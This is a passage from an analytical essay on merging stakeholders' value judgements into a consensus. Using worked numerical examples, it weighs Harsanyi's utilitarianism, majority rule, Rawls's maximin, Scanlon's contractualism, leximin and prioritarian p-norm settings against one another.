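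This criticism fits the impartial observer well, since she treats other people's lives as her own possible futures. The aggregation theorem does not need such an observer. Harsanyi called its third premise an "individualism postulate" and meant it to exclude any interests of the state beyond those of its members. But the theorem still requires society to treat a spread of utilities across people as one person would treat a spread across possible outcomes. In the fruit example, lottery 2 always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better. Under lottery 1, they do well or badly together. A critic could prefer lottery 1 for this reason and reject the premise that makes society indifferent.

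Another example from Mongin and Pivato shows a drawback of rejecting the premise. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 81 units of utility and which gets 9. Under another, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 under the first policy and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. A planner who dislikes unequal results might still choose the second, for instance because the square roots of the utilities add up to 13 instead of 12. The planner would then be overruling both people in order to make them more equal. However, if the first policy is chosen, whoever ends up with 9 will have reason to wish that the planner had chosen the second.

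The case for deferring to unanimity is weaker when people face no gamble. Eva already knows that her grade is 0.9 and that the other four are 0.4 or below. She has never agreed to a gamble that might have put her in the majority, so a designer can't justify the median to her by pointing to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite respect for the individuality of persons as a reason to seek agreement on standards instead of adding up preferences.

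### From utilities to distances

A designer who accepts Harsanyi's theorems despite these objections should add up people's utilities. The theorems support the sum-of-distances criterion only if each person's utility falls in proportion to distance.

To find out whether it does, the designer could ask each stakeholder what guaranteed gap between their values and the consensus would be as bad as a gamble with equal chances of no gap and a gap of 0.4. If utility falls with distance raised to some power, the designer can calculate that power from the answer. The table assumes that all five stakeholders in the earlier example give the same answer and have equal weight.

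| Certain gap as bad as the gamble | Utility falls with | Consensus with the highest total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | the square root of distance | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | distance | 0.30 (median) |
| 0.28 | the square of distance | 0.42 (mean) |
| 0.34 | the fourth power of distance | 0.52 |
| just under 0.40 | a very high power of distance | close to 0.55 (midpoint) |

Someone who answers 0.10 finds even a small compromise painful and would rather gamble on getting exactly what she wants. This attitude may be common among people with firm convictions, but it corresponds to p = 1/2, which is outside the range Lera-Leri and colleagues allow. At the other end, adding up utilities leads to the midpoint only if people are so averse to risk that they would accept a certain gap of almost 0.4 to avoid an even chance of 0.4. Harsanyi's theorems could therefore support almost any value of p, depending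 on how the stakeholders feel about such gambles.

Stakeholders may also give different answers. If Eva's utility fell with the square of her distance and everyone else's fell in proportion to theirs, the designer would have to add squared and unsquared gaps, which no single p does. U_p also adds up gaps over questions, but Harsanyi's theorems justify only the sum over people. A stakeholder who could tolerate losing on either safety or freedom, but not on both, has a utility that is not a sum of separate gaps.

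### Majority rule

When the judgements are yes-or-no answers, the sum-of-distances criterion amounts to majority rule, which has its own defence. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up or which side she will take. She wants to get her way as often as possible. Rae argued that she should choose majority rule, and Michael Taylor (1969) gave a general proof in *Proof of a Theorem on Majority Rule*.

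Suppose five people vote on a series of proposals, and each is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a voter gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time. If a proposal needs four votes to pass, her chance falls to 62.5%. If it needs all five, it falls to about 53%, because she can block anything she opposes but rarely gets anything she supports.

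Majority rule satisfies the larger group on every proposal, so no other rule satisfies more people on average. If everyone has the same prospects, the average share of satisfied voters is also each voter's chance of getting her way. This is close to Harsanyi's impartial observer, except that people really do face this uncertainty, which is about future votes.

The argument works only if nobody expects to be in a permanent minority. If four of the five always vote together and Eva always votes against them, majority rule still satisfies 80% of the voters, but Eva never gets her way, so she would have no self-interested reason to choose it.

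Rae's measure also treats every issue as equally important. The table of zeros that p = 1 produced from the Dutch energy consultation scores very well on this measure, because participants agree with it in about 91% of cells. Most of those cells concern values that participants never mentioned in connection with the option. Where a participant did give a reason for supporting an option, the table always differs from her view.

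Permanent minorities are more likely with a consensus value system than with a series of separate votes. A system may compute the consensus once and then apply it to many decisions, so a stakeholder who loses on whether safety outranks freedom loses again whenever the two conflict. Opinions also tend to cluster, as they did when the European countries formed two blocs, so people who lose on one entry may well lose on the next. Computing a new consensus for each context would help only if the minority also changed from one context to another.

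## Rawls's argument for the worst-off and the objections to it

Under majority rule, the same people can lose repeatedly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls denied that a larger sum of advantages for the many could outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. He argued that people choosing under fair conditions would first consider the worst position in their society.

### The original position and the difference principle

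Rawls imagined people in an "original position", choosing principles for their own society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides each person's class, talents, religion and aims in life. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and each wants a good share of primary goods such as rights, opportunities and income. Their principles apply to society's "basic structure", which includes its constitution, economic system and legal form of the family, and they can never revise their choice. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, they don't know how likely they are to end up in each social position.

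Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would first secure equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then adopt the difference principle, his rule that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

| Economic system | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
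| Regulated market | 16 | 25 | 40 | 81 |
| Unregulated market | 12 | 35 | 90 | 137 |

The difference principle selects the regulated market, where the poorest group gets 16. It rejects equal shares because, in this example, higher rewards draw people into training and demanding work, and the extra output raises the income of the poorest too.

Merging opinions produces no such extra output. Ana graded A over B at 0.2, and Eva graded it at 0.9. Moving the consensus between those grades brings it closer to one of them and further from the other, without creating anything that anyone can share.

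### When maximin is a reasonable rule

Rawls conceded that maximin is usually a poor guide to choice under uncertainty. He thought it became reasonable when three conditions hold together:

1. The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could turn out in ways she could hardly accept.

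He illustrated the rule with three possible decisions, whose results depend on circumstances the chooser can't predict. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The averages in the last column were not in his table.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
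| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects decision C, but someone who treated the circumstances as equally likely and picked the highest average would also choose C. The example therefore illustrates the rule without giving a reason to prefer it.

Rawls argued that the original position meets all three conditions. Behind the veil, the choosers have no evidence for assigning probabilities. His principles guarantee liberty and a decent standard of living, so the choosers have little reason to gamble for more. And a utilitarian society might severely restrict some people's liberty if this benefited others enough.

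According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the absence of probabilities only a minor role and relied on the other two conditions. The article also says he used maximin mainly to defend the liberties and fair opportunity. If the rival principle maximises average utility but also guarantees liberties, opportunities and a social minimum, there is no intolerable outcome left to avoid, and maximin is no longer the rational rule. The argument therefore gives the least support to the difference principle, the one part of Rawls's theory that resembles p = infinity.

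Rawls added two arguments about life after the choice. One concerns the "strains of commitment". Because the agreement is permanent, the choosers may accept only principles they could keep even if they ended up in the worst position. A utilitarian principle might require someone to accept poorer prospects for a whole lifetime so that others could prosper, and Rawls doubted that anyone could promise this in good faith.

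Rawls's other argument relies on publicity, the condition that everyone knows which principles govern their society. He thought people tend to support institutions that visibly serve their own good. Under his principles, each citizen can see that she benefits, which also supports her self-respect. To keep the losers' support, a utilitarian society would have to rely on their sympathy for the winners.

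In later work Rawls put more weight on reciprocity. By publicly accepting the difference principle, the better-off show that they do not seek advantages at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that this case depends on an unjustified way of ordering the unequal divisions that benefit everyone. He thinks the natural way to repair it leads to "restricted utility", which maximises average utility above a guaranteed minimum.

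### Harsanyi's examples

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, agreed that people should choose principles without knowing their own position, but thought that maximin ruined the idea. He argued that someone who lived by maximin could never cross a street, and he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

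Harsanyi argued that following maximin amounts to treating the worst possibility as nearly certain. The worst-off criterion can similarly give a large weight to a position that a person is unlikely to occupy. Suppose 1,000 stakeholders grade A over B at 0.3 and one grades it at 0.9. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has about a 0.1% chance of being the one at 0.9, but the criterion gives that stakeholder's position as much influence as the position of the other thousand.

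Rawls's defenders can reply that some gambles are reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes a choice between an option that pays either nothing or a large number n and an option that pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second option even when n is a million, which is normally absurd. But if you need 1/n to stay alive and have no idea how likely each result is, the second option makes sense because it guarantees that much. Taking the Chicago job also risks death, but the traveller knows that the risk is tiny.

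Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to answer in this way, because everyone knows who will gain and who will lose. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, even though the other patient would benefit much more. He made the same argument about a choice between spending a surplus on teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted student and spending it on training that would help a severely disabled person only slightly.

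Harsanyi's most general objection was that Rawls's priority for the worst-off would let even the most trivial interest of the worst-off person override the most important interests of everyone else. Rawls had defended this priority by appealing to Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource because another person needs it more does not use the person refused as a means. If it did, sacrificing one person's vital need to another's minor one would be a worse violation of Kant's principle.

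Rawls had anticipated a version of this charge, in which the difference principle seems to forbid giving the better-off a billion dollars if the worst-off would lose a penny. He answered that such choices do not arise in a society that also guarantees equal liberties and open competition for positions. In such a society, he argued, the prospects of the worst-off rise along with those of the better-off, at least up to a point.

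Rawls expected that, in a real economy, a tiny gain for the worst-off wouldn't come with large losses for others. When merging opinions, geometry provides some of the same protection. On a single question, moving the consensus 0.1 towards Eva brings it 0.1 closer to her and takes it no more than 0.1 further from anyone else, so a tiny gain for her can't mean a large loss for any other person. It can still mean a small loss for each of a great many people, and even a move from 0.49 to 0.51 would reverse the ranking that the other four want.

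The protection is weaker still when there are many questions. For a Dutch participant who had a 1 in three of the thirty value-option cells, the gaps from the table of zeros that p = 1 produced add up to 3. At p = infinity, where only the largest gap counts, the table of halves reduces her largest gap from 1 to 0.5 but raises the sum of her gaps to 15.

### Basic institutions and small decisions

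Harsanyi wrote his paper in 1973, and Rawls answered it before it appeared. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. He also replied that he did not intend the standard for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi's postscript quotes a passage in which Rawls wrote that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle".

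Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A country must also decide whether to give scarce medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people morality would change if it depended on scale.

The basic structure shapes people's prospects from birth, and they can't leave it as they might leave a club. This is a better distinction for Rawls to use than the number of people involved, which can't be what matters. In 1971 he had also explained when maximising utility on each occasion is likely to benefit everyone in the long run. The decisions must be numerous, small and roughly independent, and the losses must not keep falling on the same people. As a counterexample he gave a country that removes long-standing tariffs on imported food. Cheaper food might raise total utility,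 but it could permanently weaken the landed class relative to the industrial class.

By this test, a consensus value system comes close to being a basic institution if it governs many important decisions, lasts for years and applies to people who can't opt out. A national system for allocating welfare benefits might qualify. Even a care home with twenty residents might come close, if one set of values governed their meals, visitors and medical treatment and they had nowhere else to go. An online assistant with millions of users is less like one if they can switch to a competitor's.

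The same test raises a problem for the example of a city budget for ramps, where Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = infinity. One year's building budget is closer to a university's treatment of its students than to a constitution, so the recommendation can't rest on Rawls's authority alone. A resident who uses a wheelchair could appeal to fair equality of opportunity if stairs keep her out of the town hall. But Rawls ranks that principle above the difference principle, so the city should not weigh her access against its savings.

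### Rawls's conditions applied to a merged value system

Even a consensus that works like a basic institution may not meet Rawls's conditions for maximin. A designer who has collected the five grades knows everything relevant. A person who knew the grades, but not which of the five people she was, could calculate that she had a four-in-five chance of preferring B. The situation is closer to the original position if the stakeholders choose p before anyone collects their opinions, because nobody then knows whether her own opinion will be the extreme one.

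The conditions about the guaranteed minimum and the intolerable alternatives are hard to meet together. On a single question, the midpoint leaves the two most extreme stakeholders half the range of opinion away. The median can leave someone at most the whole range away, so the worst-off criterion can at best halve the largest gap. If the range is narrow, everyone can probably accept the median, and if it is very wide, even the midpoint may be too far from the most extreme stakeholders for them to accept. Rawls's conditions favour the midpoint only if people can tolerate a gap of half the range but not the larger gap that the median would leave.

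Suppose each of the five people can accept a consensus up to 0.5 away from their own position. The median of 0.30 is unacceptable to Eva, who is 0.60 away, while the midpoint of 0.55 is within 0.35 of everyone. But any consensus from 0.40 to 0.70 is within everyone's limit. Of these, 0.40 has the smallest total distance, 0.90 compared with 1.35 at the midpoint, and it still ranks B first. This solution is the counterpart of restricted utility, and it shows that a concern to spare people intolerable results need not lead to p = infinity.

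A designer would have to know each stakeholder's limit to use it. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues ask people how far they are willing to move, which would supply these limits, but a stakeholder could gain by understating hers.

Strains of commitment also affect the majority, because at the midpoint four of the five must live with a ranking they oppose. Harsanyi made a similar point about the original position. If someone lost a life-saving drug because her ancestor had voted for institutions that gave undue priority to the worst-off, she would have a legitimate complaint against that ancestor. Rawls's argument is strongest when one side would lose much more than the other, as when some people would lose their liberty and others some income, but such a contrast rarely appears in a table of grades.

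Publicity counts against using p = infinity to aggregate values. Once everyone knows the rule, Ana and Eva can both exaggerate, and if they report 0.0 and 1.0, the consensus is 0.5 whatever anyone really thinks. The rule also fits badly with Rawls's concern for self-respect, because Ben, Cleo and Dan would know that their grades made no difference to the result.

### The argument from complaints

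Philosophers also disagree about whether Rawls's choosers would adopt the difference principle. Johan Gustafsson, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that even without probabilities the choosers could see cases in which adopting it would serve none of their individual interests. A reply, *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, objects that he assumes what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi to different moral ideals. On his account, Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone. If Moehler is right, decision theory alone can't settle whether the worst-off should come first.

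A more direct defence of p = infinity does not use the veil. In his 1977 lecture "Equality", Thomas Nagel looked for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. T. M. Scanlon developed a related idea in "Contractualism and utilitarianism", his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He proposed that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Both accounts require comparing individual complaints one at a time, without adding them together, and choosing the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

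If the strength of a person's complaint equals her distance from the consensus, this procedure gives exactly the worst-off criterion. It also suits value aggregation better than the original position does, because stakeholders know their own opinions and don't have to imagine making an irrevocable choice in ignorance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the same tradition when they argue that standards should be justified to each stakeholder.

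A complaint can be measured by the person's distance from the consensus or by how much closer the alternative would bring them. These measures give different results for the median, 0.30, and the midpoint, 0.55.

| Stakeholder | Gap at the median | Gap at the midpoint | Effect of moving to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.35 | loses 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.00 | 0.25 | loses 0.25 |
| Cleo | 0.00 | 0.25 | loses 0.25 |
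| Dan | 0.10 | 0.15 | loses 0.05 |
| Eva | 0.60 | 0.35 | gains 0.25 |

If we measure complaints by the gap, the strongest complaint against the median is Eva's, at 0.60, and the strongest against the midpoint is 0.35, so the midpoint wins. If we measure them by what each person stands to lose, Eva's complaint against the median is 0.25, and Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a complaint of 0.25 against the midpoint. The strongest complaints are then equal, so the procedure results in a tie.

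The tie arises because, when loss is proportional to distance, a move along the scale adds its full length to the loss of everyone behind it and subtracts the same amount from the loss of everyone ahead of it. The tie disappears if loss grows with the square of distance. Eva then has 0.24 at stake, compared with 0.11 for Ana and 0.06 each for Ben and Cleo, and the midpoint wins on either measure.

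Scanlon thought the force of a person's objection to a rule depends both on how bad her position is under it and on how much better it would be under the alternative. Her objection also has to be weighed against those of people whom the alternative would harm, so being the worst off does not by itself make it decisive. On this view Eva has the better case, since her stake is as large as anyone's and she starts much further away, but her case is no longer overwhelming.

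### Whether numbers count

Comparing complaints one at a time leaves out how many people share them. John Taurek defended leaving this out in a 1977 article, "Should the Numbers Count?". He imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Many people think we should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, because each of the six stands to lose one life, their own, and nobody suffers the loss of five.

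His argument supports p = infinity less than it may seem to. It counts against adding up distances, but when the strongest complaints are equal, it recommends a lottery rather than a compromise. With the equal stakes in the table, that would mean tossing a coin between 0.30 and 0.55.

Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that we can count suffering across people without supposing that anyone feels the total. Frances Kamm, and later Scanlon, looked for a way to let numbers count without adding anything up. Suppose one person is drowning on one side of a boat and two on the other. The lone person's claim balances the claim of one of the two. If we still treated the sides as equal, the remaining person's presence would make no difference, as though her life did not matter, so her claim should break the tie.

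Applied to value aggregation, this argument supports the median. Eva's stake of 0.25 balances Ana's, and Ben and Cleo, who each have 0.25 at stake, break the tie in favour of 0.30. The same holds for any set of opinions on a single question if loss is proportional to distance. At least half of the stakeholders are at or below the median, so moving the setting up takes it further from them by the full length of the move, and at most half can gain as much. The same reasoning applies to moving it down. A method based on the principle that complaints should not be added up can therefore select the setting that minimises their sum.

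The defender of p = infinity has to insist that a larger gap comes first, however many people have smaller ones. With the thousand stakeholders at 0.3 and the single one at 0.9, choosing the median, 0.3, leaves the thousand with no gap and the dissenter with a gap of 0.6, while choosing the midpoint, 0.6, leaves all 1,001 with a gap of 0.3. The worst-off criterion selects the midpoint, and would do so even if a million people were at 0.3. With a thousand, this choice raises the total distance from 0.6 to 300.3 and puts A first against their wishes.

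Scanlon described a case in which ignoring the numbers does seem right. A worker named Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once requires interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that we should free him however many people are watching. Many people share this judgement, because missing part of a match is trivial compared with Jones's pain.

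Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defends an intermediate position on which many weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one, provided they are not too weak by comparison. The viewers' inconvenience is too weak compared with Jones's agony. The thousand moderate stakeholders have a stronger case. If everyone cares equally and loss is proportional to distance, moving the consensus 0.3 closer to the dissenter makes each of them lose as much as the dissenter gains. A gap of 0.3 is probably not too small compared with a gap of 0.6, and if so, the thousand claims easily outweigh the dissenter's.

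The dissenter could still resemble Jones if the question affected her far more than it affected the others. Suppose she can't enter any public building without a ramp, while the thousand mildly prefer to save money. Protecting her would then be reasonable because of her need, not because of her grade of 0.9.

### Which premises p = infinity needs

Defenders of p = infinity don't need the original position, but they do need three claims from the complaint argument. The first is that a gap measures a real burden, and that equal gaps are about equally heavy burdens. The second is that the strength of a complaint depends on the size of the gap, at least when two people have the same amount at stake. The third is that no number of smaller complaints can outweigh a larger one.

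The claim that the size of the gap matters is the most secure of these, because many people who reject maximin still think it is more urgent to help people who are worse off. The claim that gaps measure burdens is less secure, and it holds better for individuals with strong convictions than for countries.

The refusal to let numbers count is the least secure part of the argument. It is most convincing when one person's loss is far larger than anyone else's, as in the case of Jones. On a single question, however, the largest distance between anyone's position and the consensus is at most twice as large at the median as at the midpoint, so distances alone never produce such a contrast. The worst-off criterion is therefore easier to defend for a few people who have to live together, such as three siblings deciding how to care for a parent, than for a large population in which one unusual opinion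 can count as much as thousands of others.

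## Leximin, priority for the worse off and intermediate settings

The worst-off criterion may not give a single answer, even for a group small enough to find it attractive. On a single question, the midpoint of the extremes is always the only consensus that minimizes the largest gap. With several questions, the criterion determines the answer to the one on which people disagree most and leaves the others partly open.

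### Ties in the European survey

The country figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2022 show how much it can leave undecided. The ranges and midpoints in this table are calculated from those figures and appear in neither paper.

| Judgement | Lowest country | Highest country | Figures that tie at p = ∞ | Result in 2022 | Result in 2024 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, non-religious | −0.85 | 0.70 | −0.075 only | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.075 |
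| Adoption, religious | −0.83 | 0.54 | −0.235 to −0.055 | −0.158 | −0.148 | −0.145 |
| Divorce, non-religious | −0.45 | 0.76 | −0.015 to 0.325 | 0.234 | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| Divorce, religious | −0.50 | 0.56 | −0.215 to 0.275 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.030 |

The non-religious judgements of adoption set the largest gap at 0.775. Each range in the table therefore runs from 0.775 below the highest country's value to 0.775 above the lowest.

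Both published figures for the non-religious judgement of divorce fall within its range of tied values, so a linear program can return either. The choice may still matter to the countries, because at 0.234 Armenia is 0.684 away and Sweden 0.526, while at the midpoint both are 0.605 away. The ties also allow the score of the norm permitting divorce to fall anywhere from −0.13 to +0.30.

### How leximin breaks the ties

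Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second largest gaps, then the third largest, and so on. In the European data, it first fixes the non-religious judgement of adoption at −0.075. It then sets the religious judgement of adoption, which has the largest gap that can still shrink, to its midpoint, −0.145. Next, it sets the two judgements of divorce to 0.155 and 0.030. With these values, the divorce norm scores +0.08, so it is aligned.

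Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, derived leximin from axioms that use only ordinal comparisons of welfare, meaning who is better off than whom. d'Aspremont and Gevers reached it by a related route. In 1976 Peter Hammond proved that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies three conditions:

1. Anonymity: swapping people's names changes nothing.
2. Strong Pareto: an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
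3. Hammond equity: suppose two options differ only for two people, and the same person is worse off in both. The option that is better for that person is then the better one, however little they gain and however much the other person loses.

Pure maximin fails the strong Pareto condition. When Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva compared A with B and C with D, several consensuses tied for the smallest maximum total distance. Two were (0.50, 0.35) and (0.45, 0.40), where the first number is the grade for A over B and the second is the grade for C over D.

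| Stakeholder | Total distance from (0.50, 0.35) | Total distance from (0.45, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cleo | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Dan | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Eva | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Compared with the first, the second is closer to three people and further from nobody, yet maximin ranks the two equally. Leximin selects the second, which seems hard to object to.

Hammond equity is much more demanding. Suppose one consensus leaves two people at distances of 0.60 and 0.10 from it, and another leaves them at 0.59 and 0.58. Hammond equity requires choosing the second, which moves one person 0.48 further away to bring the other 0.01 closer. Anyone who rejected maximin because of such trade-offs has the same reason to reject leximin.

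Maximin has similar axioms. It keeps anonymity and Hammond equity, weakens strong Pareto to apply only when everybody gains, and adds continuity, which rules out sudden reversals when people's welfare changes very slightly. Leximin violates continuity. Given gaps of 0.35 and 0.10 under one option and 0.35 and 0.30 under another, leximin selects the first. If the largest gap under the first option rises to 0.351, a change too small for most surveys to measure, it selects the second.

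This instability does little harm when the consensus can take any value, because midpoints move smoothly as the grades change. It matters more when a designer must choose from a fixed list, such as three policy packages a council has drafted.

Using leximin also requires deciding whether to compare single gaps, as in the European calculation, or each person's total distance. Leximin breaks the ties within each approach but does not determine which one to use, so the five stakeholders' ranking of A and B still depends on that decision.

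Leximin also doesn't help when p = infinity gives a single, useless answer, as it did with the Dutch table of halves, because there is no tie to break.

### What happens as p grows

A designer can also approach the leximin solution by raising p. For any p strictly between 1 and infinity, exactly one consensus minimises the distance function, and as p grows this consensus approaches the one that leximin selects from the list of single gaps. Approximation theorists call that limit the strict Chebyshev solution. Descloux published a proof of the convergence in 1963, for a general problem in which the entries of the solution can depend on one another. Ziętak (2017) reports in *From the Strict Chebyshev Approximant of a Vector to the Strict Spectral* that some people question whether his proof is complete, and that a later proof by Egger and Huotari relies on a lemma whose proof is false.

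These doubts don't apply to a value system whose entries can vary freely. The sum inside U_p then splits into a separate sum for each entry, so each entry can be treated alone. With 34 equally weighted countries, U_p for one entry is at least the largest gap and at most 34^(1/p) times that gap. The consensus at p has the smallest U_p, so its largest gap is at most 34^(1/p) times the midpoint's. For the non-religious judgement of divorce, the midpoint is 0.155 and its largest gap is 0.605. At p = 100 the factor is 1.036, so the consensus's largest gap is at most 0.627. Moving away from the midpoint increases the largest gap by the distance moved, so the consensus must be within 0.022 of the midpoint.

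Marano, Navas and Quesada (2002), in *Rate of Convergence of the Discrete Polya Algorithm from Convex Sets*, use a similar inequality and allow any positive weights, so population weights and equal weights lead to the same limit. They also report that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/p when the only constraints on the solution are linear equations, such as shares adding up to 1. With other constraints, the solutions may approach a different tied consensus or, as Ziętak notes, never converge.

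As p grows, the consensus can still approach the midpoint slowly if one side is much larger than the other. Marano and colleagues work through an example that amounts to two camps of different weight, where the remaining distance to the midpoint is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the weights, divided by p. In the earlier example of a thousand stakeholders at 0.3 and one at 0.9, the consensus is 0.32 at p = 3, 0.39 at p = 5, 0.49 at p = 10 and 0.59 at p = 100, with a limit of 0.60. It passes 0.5, where the ranking changes, at about p = 11. With a million stakeholders at 0.3, it would pass 0.5 at about p = 21.

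Lowering p towards 1 breaks ties at the utilitarian end. Ziętak cites a result by Fischer that, as p falls to 1, the solutions approach the one that minimises

Σ r_i ln r_i

among all those with the smallest total distance, where r_i is the size of stakeholder i's gap. When the total is the same, this quantity is lower the more evenly the gaps are spread.

Fischer's rule would settle the tie between religiosity and permissiveness in the European survey with equal weights. It gives about 0.509 for the 34 country figures, which puts religiosity narrowly ahead. Someone who cares only about the total could still prefer a coin toss, but anyone who gives even slightly more weight to large gaps than to small ones has a reason to use Fischer's rule.

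### Priority for the worse off

Caring somewhat more about larger losses, while still adding everyone's losses up, is a moral position in its own right. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, discusses it with the help of a choice that Thomas Nagel described. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to the city, where the second child would get better treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit gives the children's welfare these illustrative figures:

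| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb, and someone who follows maximin chooses the city. A prioritarian gives the second child's one unit more weight than any one of the first child's five, but whether it outweighs all five together depends on how steeply the weights rise as well-being falls.

Prioritarians do not have to value equality itself. Someone who does may see some good in making the first child worse off even if this does not help the second, while a prioritarian sees only a loss. The label "egalitarian" for p = infinity obscures this distinction, because neither maximin nor leximin measures inequality. If one consensus is 0.6 away from everyone, and another is 0.6 away from one person but matches everyone else exactly, leximin selects the second, even though its distances are less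 equal.

The settings between 1 and infinity have the prioritarian form, provided that a stakeholder's loss is proportional to distance. Minimising U_p with equal weights is the same as minimising

Σ d_i^p

where d_i is the distance of stakeholder i. The marginal weight of that person's distance, meaning how much a small increase in it counts, is proportional to d_i^(p−1), the same power that sets each person's pull on the consensus. At p = 1 everyone has the same marginal weight, as utilitarians want. Above 1, the weight rises with distance. Someone 0.6 from the consensus is six times as far away as someone at 0.1, so their marginal weight is 6^(p−1) times as large:

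| p | Marginal weight at 0.6 relative to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,296 |
| 10 | about 10 million |

The weights also determine how many people close to the consensus can outweigh one person far from it. At p = 2, bringing one person at distance 0.6 slightly closer justifies moving up to six people at distance 0.1 the same small amount further away. At p = 3, it justifies moving up to 36. At every finite p, enough people at 0.1 can outweigh the person at 0.6, whereas under the worst-off criterion no number can.

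It also gives prioritarians an awkward result in Scanlon's example of Jones, the worker receiving electric shocks in the transmitter room. If losses add up after weighting, enough football fans missing fifteen minutes of a match would outweigh his agony. A higher p increases the number of fans required but doesn't remove the problem. On a single question, where nobody can lose more than the dissenter gains, it is easier to accept that the number of people on each side should count.

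Economists use a similar family of weights for income. Atkinson's approach sums x^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over everyone's incomes x, using log x when ε = 1, where ε measures aversion to inequality. An extra pound has weight x^(−ε), so at ε = 1 someone with a sixth of another person's income gets six times the weight. The exponent p − 1 does for distances what ε does for incomes. With Parfit's figures, Atkinson's formula selects the suburb at ε = 1 and the city only once ε reaches about 1.9.

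However, the two families treat well-off people differently. Under Atkinson's formula, a millionaire's extra pound always counts for something, though very little. Under the distance formula, a stakeholder who agrees perfectly with the consensus has a marginal weight of zero whenever p is above 1. At p = 2, moving such a person 0.01 away adds 0.0001 to the total, while moving someone from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.0121. A prioritarian who thinks even the first small loss should count could add each person's distance to its square, but no single value of p is equivalent to that sum.

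### One person's losses and several people's

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that prioritarians treat one person's possible losses like losses to different people. They imagine someone who will develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal chances. Before she knows which, she must choose between a treatment that works only for the slight impairment and one that works only for the severe one. If she would gain equally from either and has no preference, a stranger choosing for her need not have one either. But if some people will certainly develop the slight impairment and others the severe one, their interests conflict, and the stranger has reason to help those who will be severely impaired. A prioritarian favours treating the severe impairment in both cases.

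Suppose Eva has an equal chance of ending up 0.2 or 0.6 from next year's consensus. A designer can reduce either the 0.2 distance by 0.12 or the 0.6 distance by 0.10. If Eva's loss is proportional to distance, she prefers the first option. At p = 2, the designer compares squared distances, which the first option reduces by 0.034 and the second by 0.110. The designer would therefore choose the second option against Eva's preference, even though the choice affects nobody else.

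*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Prioritarianism may disregard the unity of an individual's life, but this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributing benefits among people. A more cautious prioritarian could apply the extra weight only when people's interests conflict, and otherwise follow the person's own preferences. This seems the better option for a designer, who has little reason to worry more about Eva's gamble than she does.

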